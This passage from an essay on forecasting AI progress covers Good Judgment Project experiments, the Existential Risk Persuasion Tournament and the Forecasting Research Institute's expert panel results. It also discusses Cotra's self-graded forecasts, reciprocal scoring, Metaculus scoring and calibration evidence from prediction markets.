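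Public bets on AI meet few of these conditions. The bettors have usually stated their views already, they know what their followers think, and many onlookers want a particular side to win. Based on the research, we would expect bettors to be defensive. Barnett is a partial exception, because he reviewed his milestones critically while the bet was still open, but his readers were unusually inclined to reward people for admitting mistakes. Asking forecasters for a probability before they have taken a public side should work better than challenging them afterwards.

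In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favoured asking people to justify how they reached a judgment rather than rewarding them for results. The Good Judgment Project tested this in its fourth year with 1,850 people and 137 questions over ten months. It gave everyone the same training, then randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems. The results group was scored only on accuracy. The process group was scored half on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. The third group was scored equally on results and process.

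The results group did best. Its average forecast had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for the mixed group and 0.165 for the process group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the results and process groups grew during the season. Among individuals, though, the difference was only about 0.01 and barely statistically significant. Another group, which was not held accountable for anything, scored 0.205, but its members had joined in a different way and received no training, so this comparison is less reliable.

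The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their predictions 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for the results group's explanations. On average, these changes did not improve accuracy any more than those prompted by the results group. An eloquent explanation of an AI forecast may therefore persuade more readers without being better evidence.

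Two features of the experiment weaken its evidence against judging people on process. The results group received accuracy scores throughout the season, while the process group learned how questions had turned out but got its accuracy scores only at the end. The results group may have done better because of this extra feedback. The researchers also tested only one way to score a process, and it rewarded habits that could become empty routines.

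### Feedback and practice

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day learns the result a day later, about 365 times a year. Mellers and colleagues (2014) add expert bridge players predicting whether they will make a contract, and people betting on horse races. All three groups get clear, repeated feedback, but these examples are not experiments. Weather forecasters also have good computer models and long records of similar days, so their calibration doesn't show how much feedback alone helps.

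Laboratory studies come closer to isolating the effect of training. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who gave people 45 minutes of calibration training followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. A study published in 2000 used six two-hour sessions. This kind of training reduced overconfidence, but the effect faded with time. It also carried over only partly to other tasks, so someone who learns to judge their certainty about quiz questions may still be overconfident about AI.

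The benefits of the Good Judgment Project's lesson lasted longer, through the whole forecasting year, and applied to subjects from elections to missile tests, perhaps because people kept practising and receiving scores. Yet participants with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Repeated scoring may help people keep good habits without making them steadily better, or most of the learning may happen early.

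A smaller tournament shows how hard it is to recognize improvement without a randomized experiment. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds of COVID-19 forecasting by public health practitioners in England, with seventeen people in the first round and nine of them in the second. The median skill score rose from 0.27 to 0.40, where 0 is the score of someone with no information. The nine who returned had done about as well as the others in the first round, so selection probably doesn't explain the rise, but the second set of questions may have been easier. Three of the nine got worse, and if each person had been equally likely to get better or worse, three or fewer would have got worse about a quarter of the time.

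More information does not guarantee better calibration either. In a 1965 study that Moore and colleagues cite, psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more about patients' lives, but did not become correspondingly more accurate. Someone who follows every AI release could have the same problem, especially if they never write down their forecasts.

### Forecasting and political moderation

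A tournament might also moderate the views of people who disagree. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested this in a 2019 paper in *Cognition*. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives the example of people who think Donald Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save factory workers from disaster. A tournament asks them for probabilities instead.

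Researchers recruited people for a forecasting tournament on US politics and randomly assigned only some of them to take part. According to Harford, the forecasters ended up with more moderate views on several policy areas and were less inclined to see the other side as full of extremists. He suggests that forecasters discover gaps in their knowledge, as people do when they try to explain how a flush toilet works.

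More moderate opinions are not necessarily better calibrated. If the evidence supports an extreme view, moving towards the middle makes a person less accurate, and Harford grants that centrism isn't always a virtue. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the project, notes that the participants reported their own attitudes. They may have wanted to sound open-minded after months of forecasting.

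A newer randomized experiment with 400 participants tried to teach humility directly, through a structured conversation with a language model. A control group spent the same amount of time on something else. The conversation raised scores on a measure of intellectual humility, but people can become more willing to admit they might be wrong without getting better at judging how likely that is.

### Questions that resolve once

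The tournament's questions were easier to learn from than the main disputes about AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that they generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. On average, a question stayed open for less than four months. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2040 may wait 14 years for one result, while a weather forecaster would receive about 5,000 in that time.

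AI forecasters can practise on questions that resolve sooner, such as benchmark scores or company revenues. This should at least reveal people who say they are 95% sure but are right only 70% of the time. But none of these experiments tested whether good calibration on one-year questions carries over to questions that take decades to resolve, and Tetlock's experts were far more overconfident about the long term in their own fields.

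The training may also be less useful for forecasting AI. Its advice to look up how often similar events have happened works best when people agree on which events are similar, and learning about base rates doesn't settle which comparison to use. Caplan's base rate for new technologies, for example, misled him about GPT-4. Someone who compared AI with earlier improvements in language models would have started from a very different number.

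Tetlock's test of how experts change their minds is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require waiting for the final outcome. A forecaster can write down today how much a particular result next year should change their probability of AGI by 2040, and others can check whether they make the change. Christiano took the first step in 2022, when he wrote how far an olympiad gold would move his views. A forecaster who kept every such promise could still be badly calibrated about 2040, but others would at least know that evidence could change the forecaster's mind.

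## Dated probability forecasts by experts and panels

Forecasters can put numbers on record without finding anyone to bet against. A registered forecast is a probability or range for a defined event, which the forecaster publishes with a date before anyone knows the outcome. "AI will soon transform mathematics" does not qualify. A 20% chance that AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030 would qualify, if the forecaster also wrote down how much help counts and who will decide. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for each.)

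The public record also has to be complete. Suppose someone privately makes 20 forecasts about unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening. There is an 88% chance that at least one will come true, and the forecaster can then publicize only the correct ones. If all 20 are public from the start, readers can count the misses too.

### What a forecaster saves by not betting

Unlike a bettor, a forecaster doesn't need to find someone who disagrees. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for a question on which they differed. Either could have published a probability for every question Cotra raised, including those on which they agreed. A forecaster also doesn't have to lock up money for eight years or pursue a loser who won't pay.

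A probability forecast is also more exact than a bet. Someone who accepts a bet at even odds shows at most that their probability is above 50%, while a forecaster can say 63%. Farah's company shares gave her a reason to bet against the fast progress she expected, but they give her no reason to misstate a probability unless a large prize depends on it.

Resolution criteria for a forecast take as much work to write as those for a bet, but forecasters may write them less carefully. A bettor's counterparty has a reason to look for loopholes before signing, while nobody does when one person writes the question, answers it and grades the answer.

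Forecasters also have less to lose by exaggerating. Organizers can pay them according to a proper scoring rule, but offering a single prize can still give them a reason to exaggerate. If a hundred people compete for the prize on a few questions, the winner will probably be someone who gave extreme probabilities and got lucky.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of discussion over four months. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The discussions did little to narrow disagreement about extinction, but they left a dated record of what each group expected.

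By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the mathematical olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
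| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The log score, on which lower is better, shows how costly the olympiad forecasts were.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Log score after a gold | Log score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.77 | 0.02 |
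| Domain experts | 8.6% | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Toss-up | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The superforecasters' score was 1.32 worse than the experts'. If no AI had won gold, it would have been about 0.07 better. They would therefore need about 20 similar questions to resolve in their favor to offset this loss. The two groups look much closer on the Brier score, which was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

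The experts gave the four outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by a combined factor of about 65. The outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably led to all four, so this factor isn't the strong evidence for the experts' view of AI that it would otherwise be. If the four outcomes were effectively a single event, the factor would be between two and four.

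The experts did not do better overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. On climate technology, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate.

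Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Barnett lost his bet on the seven milestones because he overlooked where existing trends were heading, so anyone forecasting a benchmark should probably start from the trend. A one-off event, such as a first gold medal, has no obvious trend to extend.

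The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that makes the median more accurate than about 84% of participants. But there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend.

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose views on extinction to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference in the probabilities the groups gave for various catastrophes by 2100. With only 38 questions, luck affects the accuracy scores, which would hide a weak relationship. But the result does not support optimists or pessimists who claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

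One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming one person as the judge avoids a dispute over the definition of AGI, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as progress in AI.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute started a second project in June 2025, with shorter surveys and many more questions about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

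Each monthly survey has five or six questions. The median expert took 44 minutes to answer, or about eight minutes a question, and experts earn $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys. At that pace, they earn about $227 an hour, plus any prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. By comparison, ten hours of drafting for a $1,000 olympiad bet would have earned each side an expected $4 an hour. Inside information also makes bets with company employees suspect, whereas several of the experts skip questions on which they have it.

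When the answer is a quantity, the panel usually asks for three numbers. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, with a one-in-four chance each that the share would be below 9% or above 28%. The scoring rule rewards honest limits. For the lower limit, the penalty per point is three times as large when the forecast is too high as when it is too low, so a forecaster does best to name a number with a 25% chance of being too high. Over many questions, about half of the outcomes should fall between a well-calibrated forecaster's two limits.

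People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who don't. Of those who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, which barely changed the results. The background information a panel gives its members can also affect their answers. This panel told members that AI assisted with 2% of working hours, but the researchers behind that figure later revised it to about 4%, so some of the growth that members predicted had already happened.

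In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question for the first time. The question, first asked in 2025, was how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

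*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In this case, almost as many people made large downward changes to their estimates as large upward ones during nine months of fast progress. Some may have had good reasons, but the pattern looks like a small shared change of mind plus a lot of noise.

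Experts in the same survey estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecasts were an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' date for AGI therefore overstates their confidence.

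One set of forecasts was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The record stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

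### Scoring a forecast about famous problems

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less.

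Two of the problems were solved within about 14 months. By 10 September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics. OpenAI then released the proof in a form that anyone can check by computer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long and that two organizations behind the Lean proof checker and its library endorsed it the next day.

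If the question resolves as "yes", the experts' 20% for 2030 will earn a Brier score of 0.64 and a log score of 1.61.

| Deadline | Median expert forecast | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The panel's criteria leave some doubt about how the question with the earliest deadline, 2027, will resolve. They require credible reports by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it before it pays. The criteria don't mention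 payment as a requirement, but some panel members had given low probabilities because the institute's rules require at least two years between publication and prize. On their reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and a 10% forecast will score 0.01, whereas it would score 0.81 if the same proof led to a "yes".

The five specialists would have to consider how people and AI divided the work. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The specialists would have to judge whether he could have managed without this help, which sounds substantial.

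One result can't show that the median expert was badly calibrated, but it does favour the optimists on the panel. An onlooker who had equally trusted a forecaster who said 50% and one who said 10% should now give the first an 83% chance of having had the better number. The panellists' written reasons help explain why they differed. Optimists cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was within about 18 months of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about them. Navier–Stokes was solved only a few months later than the DeepMind forecast, although by a rival company.

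### A percentage that was not a probability

The institute at first misreported the question behind the panel's most widely repeated number. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cancer treatments on its own. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

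*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that nobody can work out a person's probability from such an answer. Suppose Mei gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The panel scores this kind of question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

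0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%.

She would report almost the same number as the average expert, even though she would consider rapid progress less than half as likely as the published sentence implied.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the indirect question by saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a fair reason, but the institute could have prevented the confusion by also asking each member for their own probability. The correction also doesn't fix the answers of members who misread the question, as at least one superforecaster said he did. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, on AI in classrooms, because members understood it in opposite ways.

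Better drafting doesn't remove every surprise. In a later survey wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Many readers would say that the event had happened, but the criteria were public and nobody lost money, so the institute could simply explain why the order didn't meet them.

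### People who publish and grade their own numbers

Ajeya Cotra, who had suggested questions to Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021, now publishes her own forecasts every year. In December 2024 she answered an annual survey by Sage, the group behind the website AI Digest. The survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, and one each about revenue and public concern. Sage later published the outcomes, so Cotra did not have to determine them herself.

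In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She badly underestimated the leading companies' combined annualized revenue, predicting that it would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey's starting figure, which a friend of hers put nearer $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that figure would have given a prediction of about $24 billion.

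She expected annualized revenue of $110 billion at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by then, and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of AI. She listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she thought it had about a 20% chance of managing. In August she checked all ten forecasts on Planned Obsolescence.

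| Area | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Four minutes with a plot | Close | A film fit for a festival | Not done |
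| Designing games | A poor but sellable visual novel | Probably done | A game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Two AI models, Fable and Sol, helped with the grading and disagreed about the party. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organized one that nobody documented, and Sol rated it unlikely. Cotra decided that AI had met her prediction about the paper in spirit, because it had settled more than a dozen open questions. Several people objected that it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

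Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks should be done by December. If AI also manages the short video and nothing else changes, a grader who is strict on these two judgments would count four tasks as done, and a generous one would count six. Her Brier score would be 0.10 either way, because each grader would find exactly one surprise. But the strict grader would conclude that she had expected slightly too much of AI, and the generous one that she had expected too little.

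Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes, since she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

State of AI Report (2026) makes yearly predictions without probabilities and marks its earlier ones as hits or partial hits. It had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard, and counted a hit when Kimi K3 came first in a web development ranking, while noting that this was not an overall lead. Readers can check such a record, but they can't measure calibration from it without probabilities.

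### Questions that resolve too late

Many of the panel's questions won't resolve for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median expert forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 85 years if it is slow. Most of the experts will be dead by then. At most one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the scenarios can happen.

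An organizer can instead reward people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. If each forecaster expects the others to weigh the evidence honestly, the best way to predict their answers is to weigh the same evidence. The organizer can pay everyone within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers soon became known. People rewarded for predicting other forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people whose pay did not depend on their answers. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence for using the method to forecast AGI in 2040, because on short questions forecasters can expect everyone to move towards an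 answer that will soon be known.

Reciprocal scoring works badly for someone with a good reason to disagree with the group. Suppose Omar had privately given an AI a 30% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and knew that most superforecasters would say about 2%. Reporting 2% would have earned him the full reward for matching the others, but worsened his Brier score after the gold from 0.49 to 0.96. Hanson wanted betting markets to reward people like Wegener, but this method would reward them for hiding their views. An organizer can reduce the damage by also asking for each person's own probability, but has no way to reward an honest answer.

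Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring as one option for later surveys but did not use it in the first three. For some questions without reliable data, they plan to use the panel's estimate on the resolution date as the answer. By then, panel members can see much of what has happened, so this is safer than rewarding agreement about the distant future.

Another approach is to judge the forecasters instead of the forecast. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu find in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) look for signs of skill that organizers can use before enough questions have resolved, including how a person's forecasts compare with other people's. Both methods assume that skill carries over to the questions that matter, and the 2022 tournament has so far shown no link between short-run accuracy and views about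 the long run.

### Does registering a forecast make it better?

These projects have mostly shown how good people's forecasts are. The tournament's participants spent four months forecasting and were rewarded for accuracy, yet they still gave low probabilities to rapid AI progress. There was no comparison group that considered the same questions without writing down numbers, so the results can't show whether writing them down helped.

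Karger's experiment suggests that rewarding accuracy improves forecasts, but it doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. It also doesn't show the effect of registering a forecast by itself, because the participants who weren't rewarded for accuracy gave probabilities too. Cotra's record is too short to settle much, but it shows how feedback can mislead. She learned that she had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, but by March 2026 her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do already looked too low.

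The monthly panel's organizers could test the effect directly by showing a random half of the members how their earlier forecasts had scored and comparing the two halves' calibration a year later.

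## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets let almost anyone forecast at any time on thousands of questions, whereas an expert panel answers a few questions a month and its organizers choose the members. On a forecasting platform, people state probabilities, which the site combines and scores, and they do not have to stake money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers can read the price as a probability. Both handle some of the work that makes a private bet burdensome.

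### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus users give a probability for a yes-or-no question or a range for a date or quantity. They can change their forecast until the question closes. The site's main aggregate forecast, the Community Prediction, is the median of all users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In 2023 Metaculus also published a second aggregate, which gave more weight to users with good records and moved the result away from 50%.

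A user's peer score compares their log score with other people's on the same question. Against a single opponent, it is

100 × ln(user's probability for what happened / opponent's probability for it).

Suppose Priya gives an event an 80% chance and everyone else gives it 50%. She gains 47 points if it happens and loses 92 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, she gains 19 points on average. She can't change anyone else's forecast, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. The scores on each question add up to zero, so nobody can climb the rankings just by picking easy questions.

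According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction averages 14.8 points and has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. It has an advantage over most individual forecasters because someone is always updating it. But while one person can reach the top ten by luck, the crowd's place there in every period is almost certainly due to combining forecasts.

### Markets that supply the other side

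On Manifold, anyone can write a question and bet on it with play money called mana. Bettors trade against a formula, so they don't have to find a person who disagrees with them. In a simplified version, the site starts with a pool of 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, each of which pays one mana if it turns out right. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, which is 50% at the start. If Priya spends 50 mana on "yes", the site adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then gives her "yes" shares until the number of "yes" shares times the number of "no" shares is back to 10,000. She receives 83 shares, and the price rises to 69%.

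Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Their contracts pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't (Le 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). If one trader offers 60 cents for "yes" and another offers 40 cents for "no", the exchange matches them and holds the dollar until the question resolves. The winner doesn't have to chase the loser for payment, as Annan had to after his climate bet.

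| | Finding a counterparty | Collecting | Tied-up money | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Unnecessary | Nothing to collect except prizes | None | Staff decide |
| Manifold | A formula trades with anyone | Automatic | Play money | Usually the question's author decides |
| Kalshi | The exchange matches traders | Automatic | Real money | The exchange decides |
| Polymarket | The exchange matches traders | Automatic | Real money | Disputes can go to a vote |

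An exchange can match traders only if people want to take both sides of a bet. Half of the Kalshi markets that Le studied had 47 trades or fewer, and two-thirds of all trades on Kalshi were about sports.

### Reading a price as a probability

A market price can differ from traders' average belief. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski considered traders with equal budgets who each spend everything on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 60 cents, the market balances only if 60% of them think the event is more than 60% likely. Those traders could put the chance anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the rest could put it anywhere from 0% to 60%, so the average belief could be anywhere between 36% and 84%. If traders instead bet the Kelly fraction of their wealth, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Real traders probably fall somewhere in between.

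Prices can be well calibrated whatever traders believe. Le checked this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and found that calibration depended on the subject and the time left on the contract. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69% of the time.

Prices more than a month before a contract ended were generally too close to 50%. Le estimates that, on average, a price of 70 cents on such a Kalshi contract corresponds to a probability of about 75%, and a price of 10 cents to about 5%. Le sorted the Kalshi contracts into six subjects, none of which was AI, so it isn't clear which correction a reader should apply to a price for AGI by 2030. But long shots have tended to be overpriced, which makes a 10% market price weaker evidence that a distant AI event is a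 serious possibility.

### Markets against combined forecasts

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls prediction markets the most accurate method available for calibrated forecasts. A large experiment published by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in 2017 gives reason to doubt this. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project either to trade on a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, and compared the results on 261 questions over two seasons.

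Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the average for underconfidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that markets often match or beat polls. That claim fits the first result better than the second.

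The weighted forecasts had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. Many questions about AI are long-running, which favours platforms like Metaculus. However, the market in the experiment used play money and its traders competed for rankings, so a busy real-money exchange might have done better.

In 2019 Jason Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and Mellers reported a more direct test of whether people's trades are more informative than their stated beliefs, as advocates of betting would expect. They asked traders to state a probability before each trade. When combined with the same kind of weighting, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the market price, and using both together was more accurate than using the price alone. The traders may have thought harder about their answers because they were about to trade, but the study is still good evidence that asking people can work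 as well as making them bet.

Two older studies compare real-money and play-money prediction markets. In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared one market of each kind on 208 American football games. Each market's favourites won about two-thirds of the time, and the play-money prices were as accurate as the real-money prices. In 2006 Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on subjects other than sports. Neither study assigned traders to markets at random, so real-money markets may simply attract better-informed people. The 2006 result is probably more relevant to AI questions, since knowledge about AI is harder to get than football results.

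### The record on AI questions

In a 2023 review of its own AI forecasts, Metaculus reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, and that the more heavily weighted aggregate scored 0.182. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* puts the Community Prediction's score across all subjects at 0.126, so the crowd did much worse on AI than it usually does.

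The company pointed out that always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but that score is easy to beat. About 70% of the site's questions resolve as "no". If the AI questions followed this pattern, answering 30% to all of them would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the crowd.

Harder questions could explain the gap between 0.207 and 0.126. A perfectly calibrated forecaster averages 0.207 on events that each have a 29% chance of happening and 0.126 on events that each have a 15% chance. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out fairly bad calibration.

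The crowd did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Its error was a little over half the error from treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a separate set of questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on Metaculus. Higher is better, and each extra point means the forecast gave twice as much probability to what happened. A Metaculus researcher objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, while most questions on the site close much later.

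Forecasters in this tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the questions as a whole showed no bias. A temporary jump in the price of graphics chips caused some of the errors about computing. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but expected forecasters to learn from the error.

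They may have done so. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the aggregate forecast in the survey about 2025 that Cotra also answered was about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. Two years before Prieto's analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. A reader who then discounted all the crowd's AI forecasts would have done worse on the benchmarks that followed.

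The most quoted forecasts, about when AGI will arrive, have no outcomes to check them against. They also depend on the method used to combine individual estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and other sites. In January 2023, the team's combined forecast gave about a 28% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030. Samotsvety drops the most extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean of the odds combines forecasts of 10% and 50% into 25%, while an ordinary average gives 30%.

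### Resolving thousands of questions

For years, Metaculus users have followed an AGI question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a mathematics exam for American school leavers, and learn to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984. These tests are specific, but a system could pass them all without having what most people mean by general intelligence.

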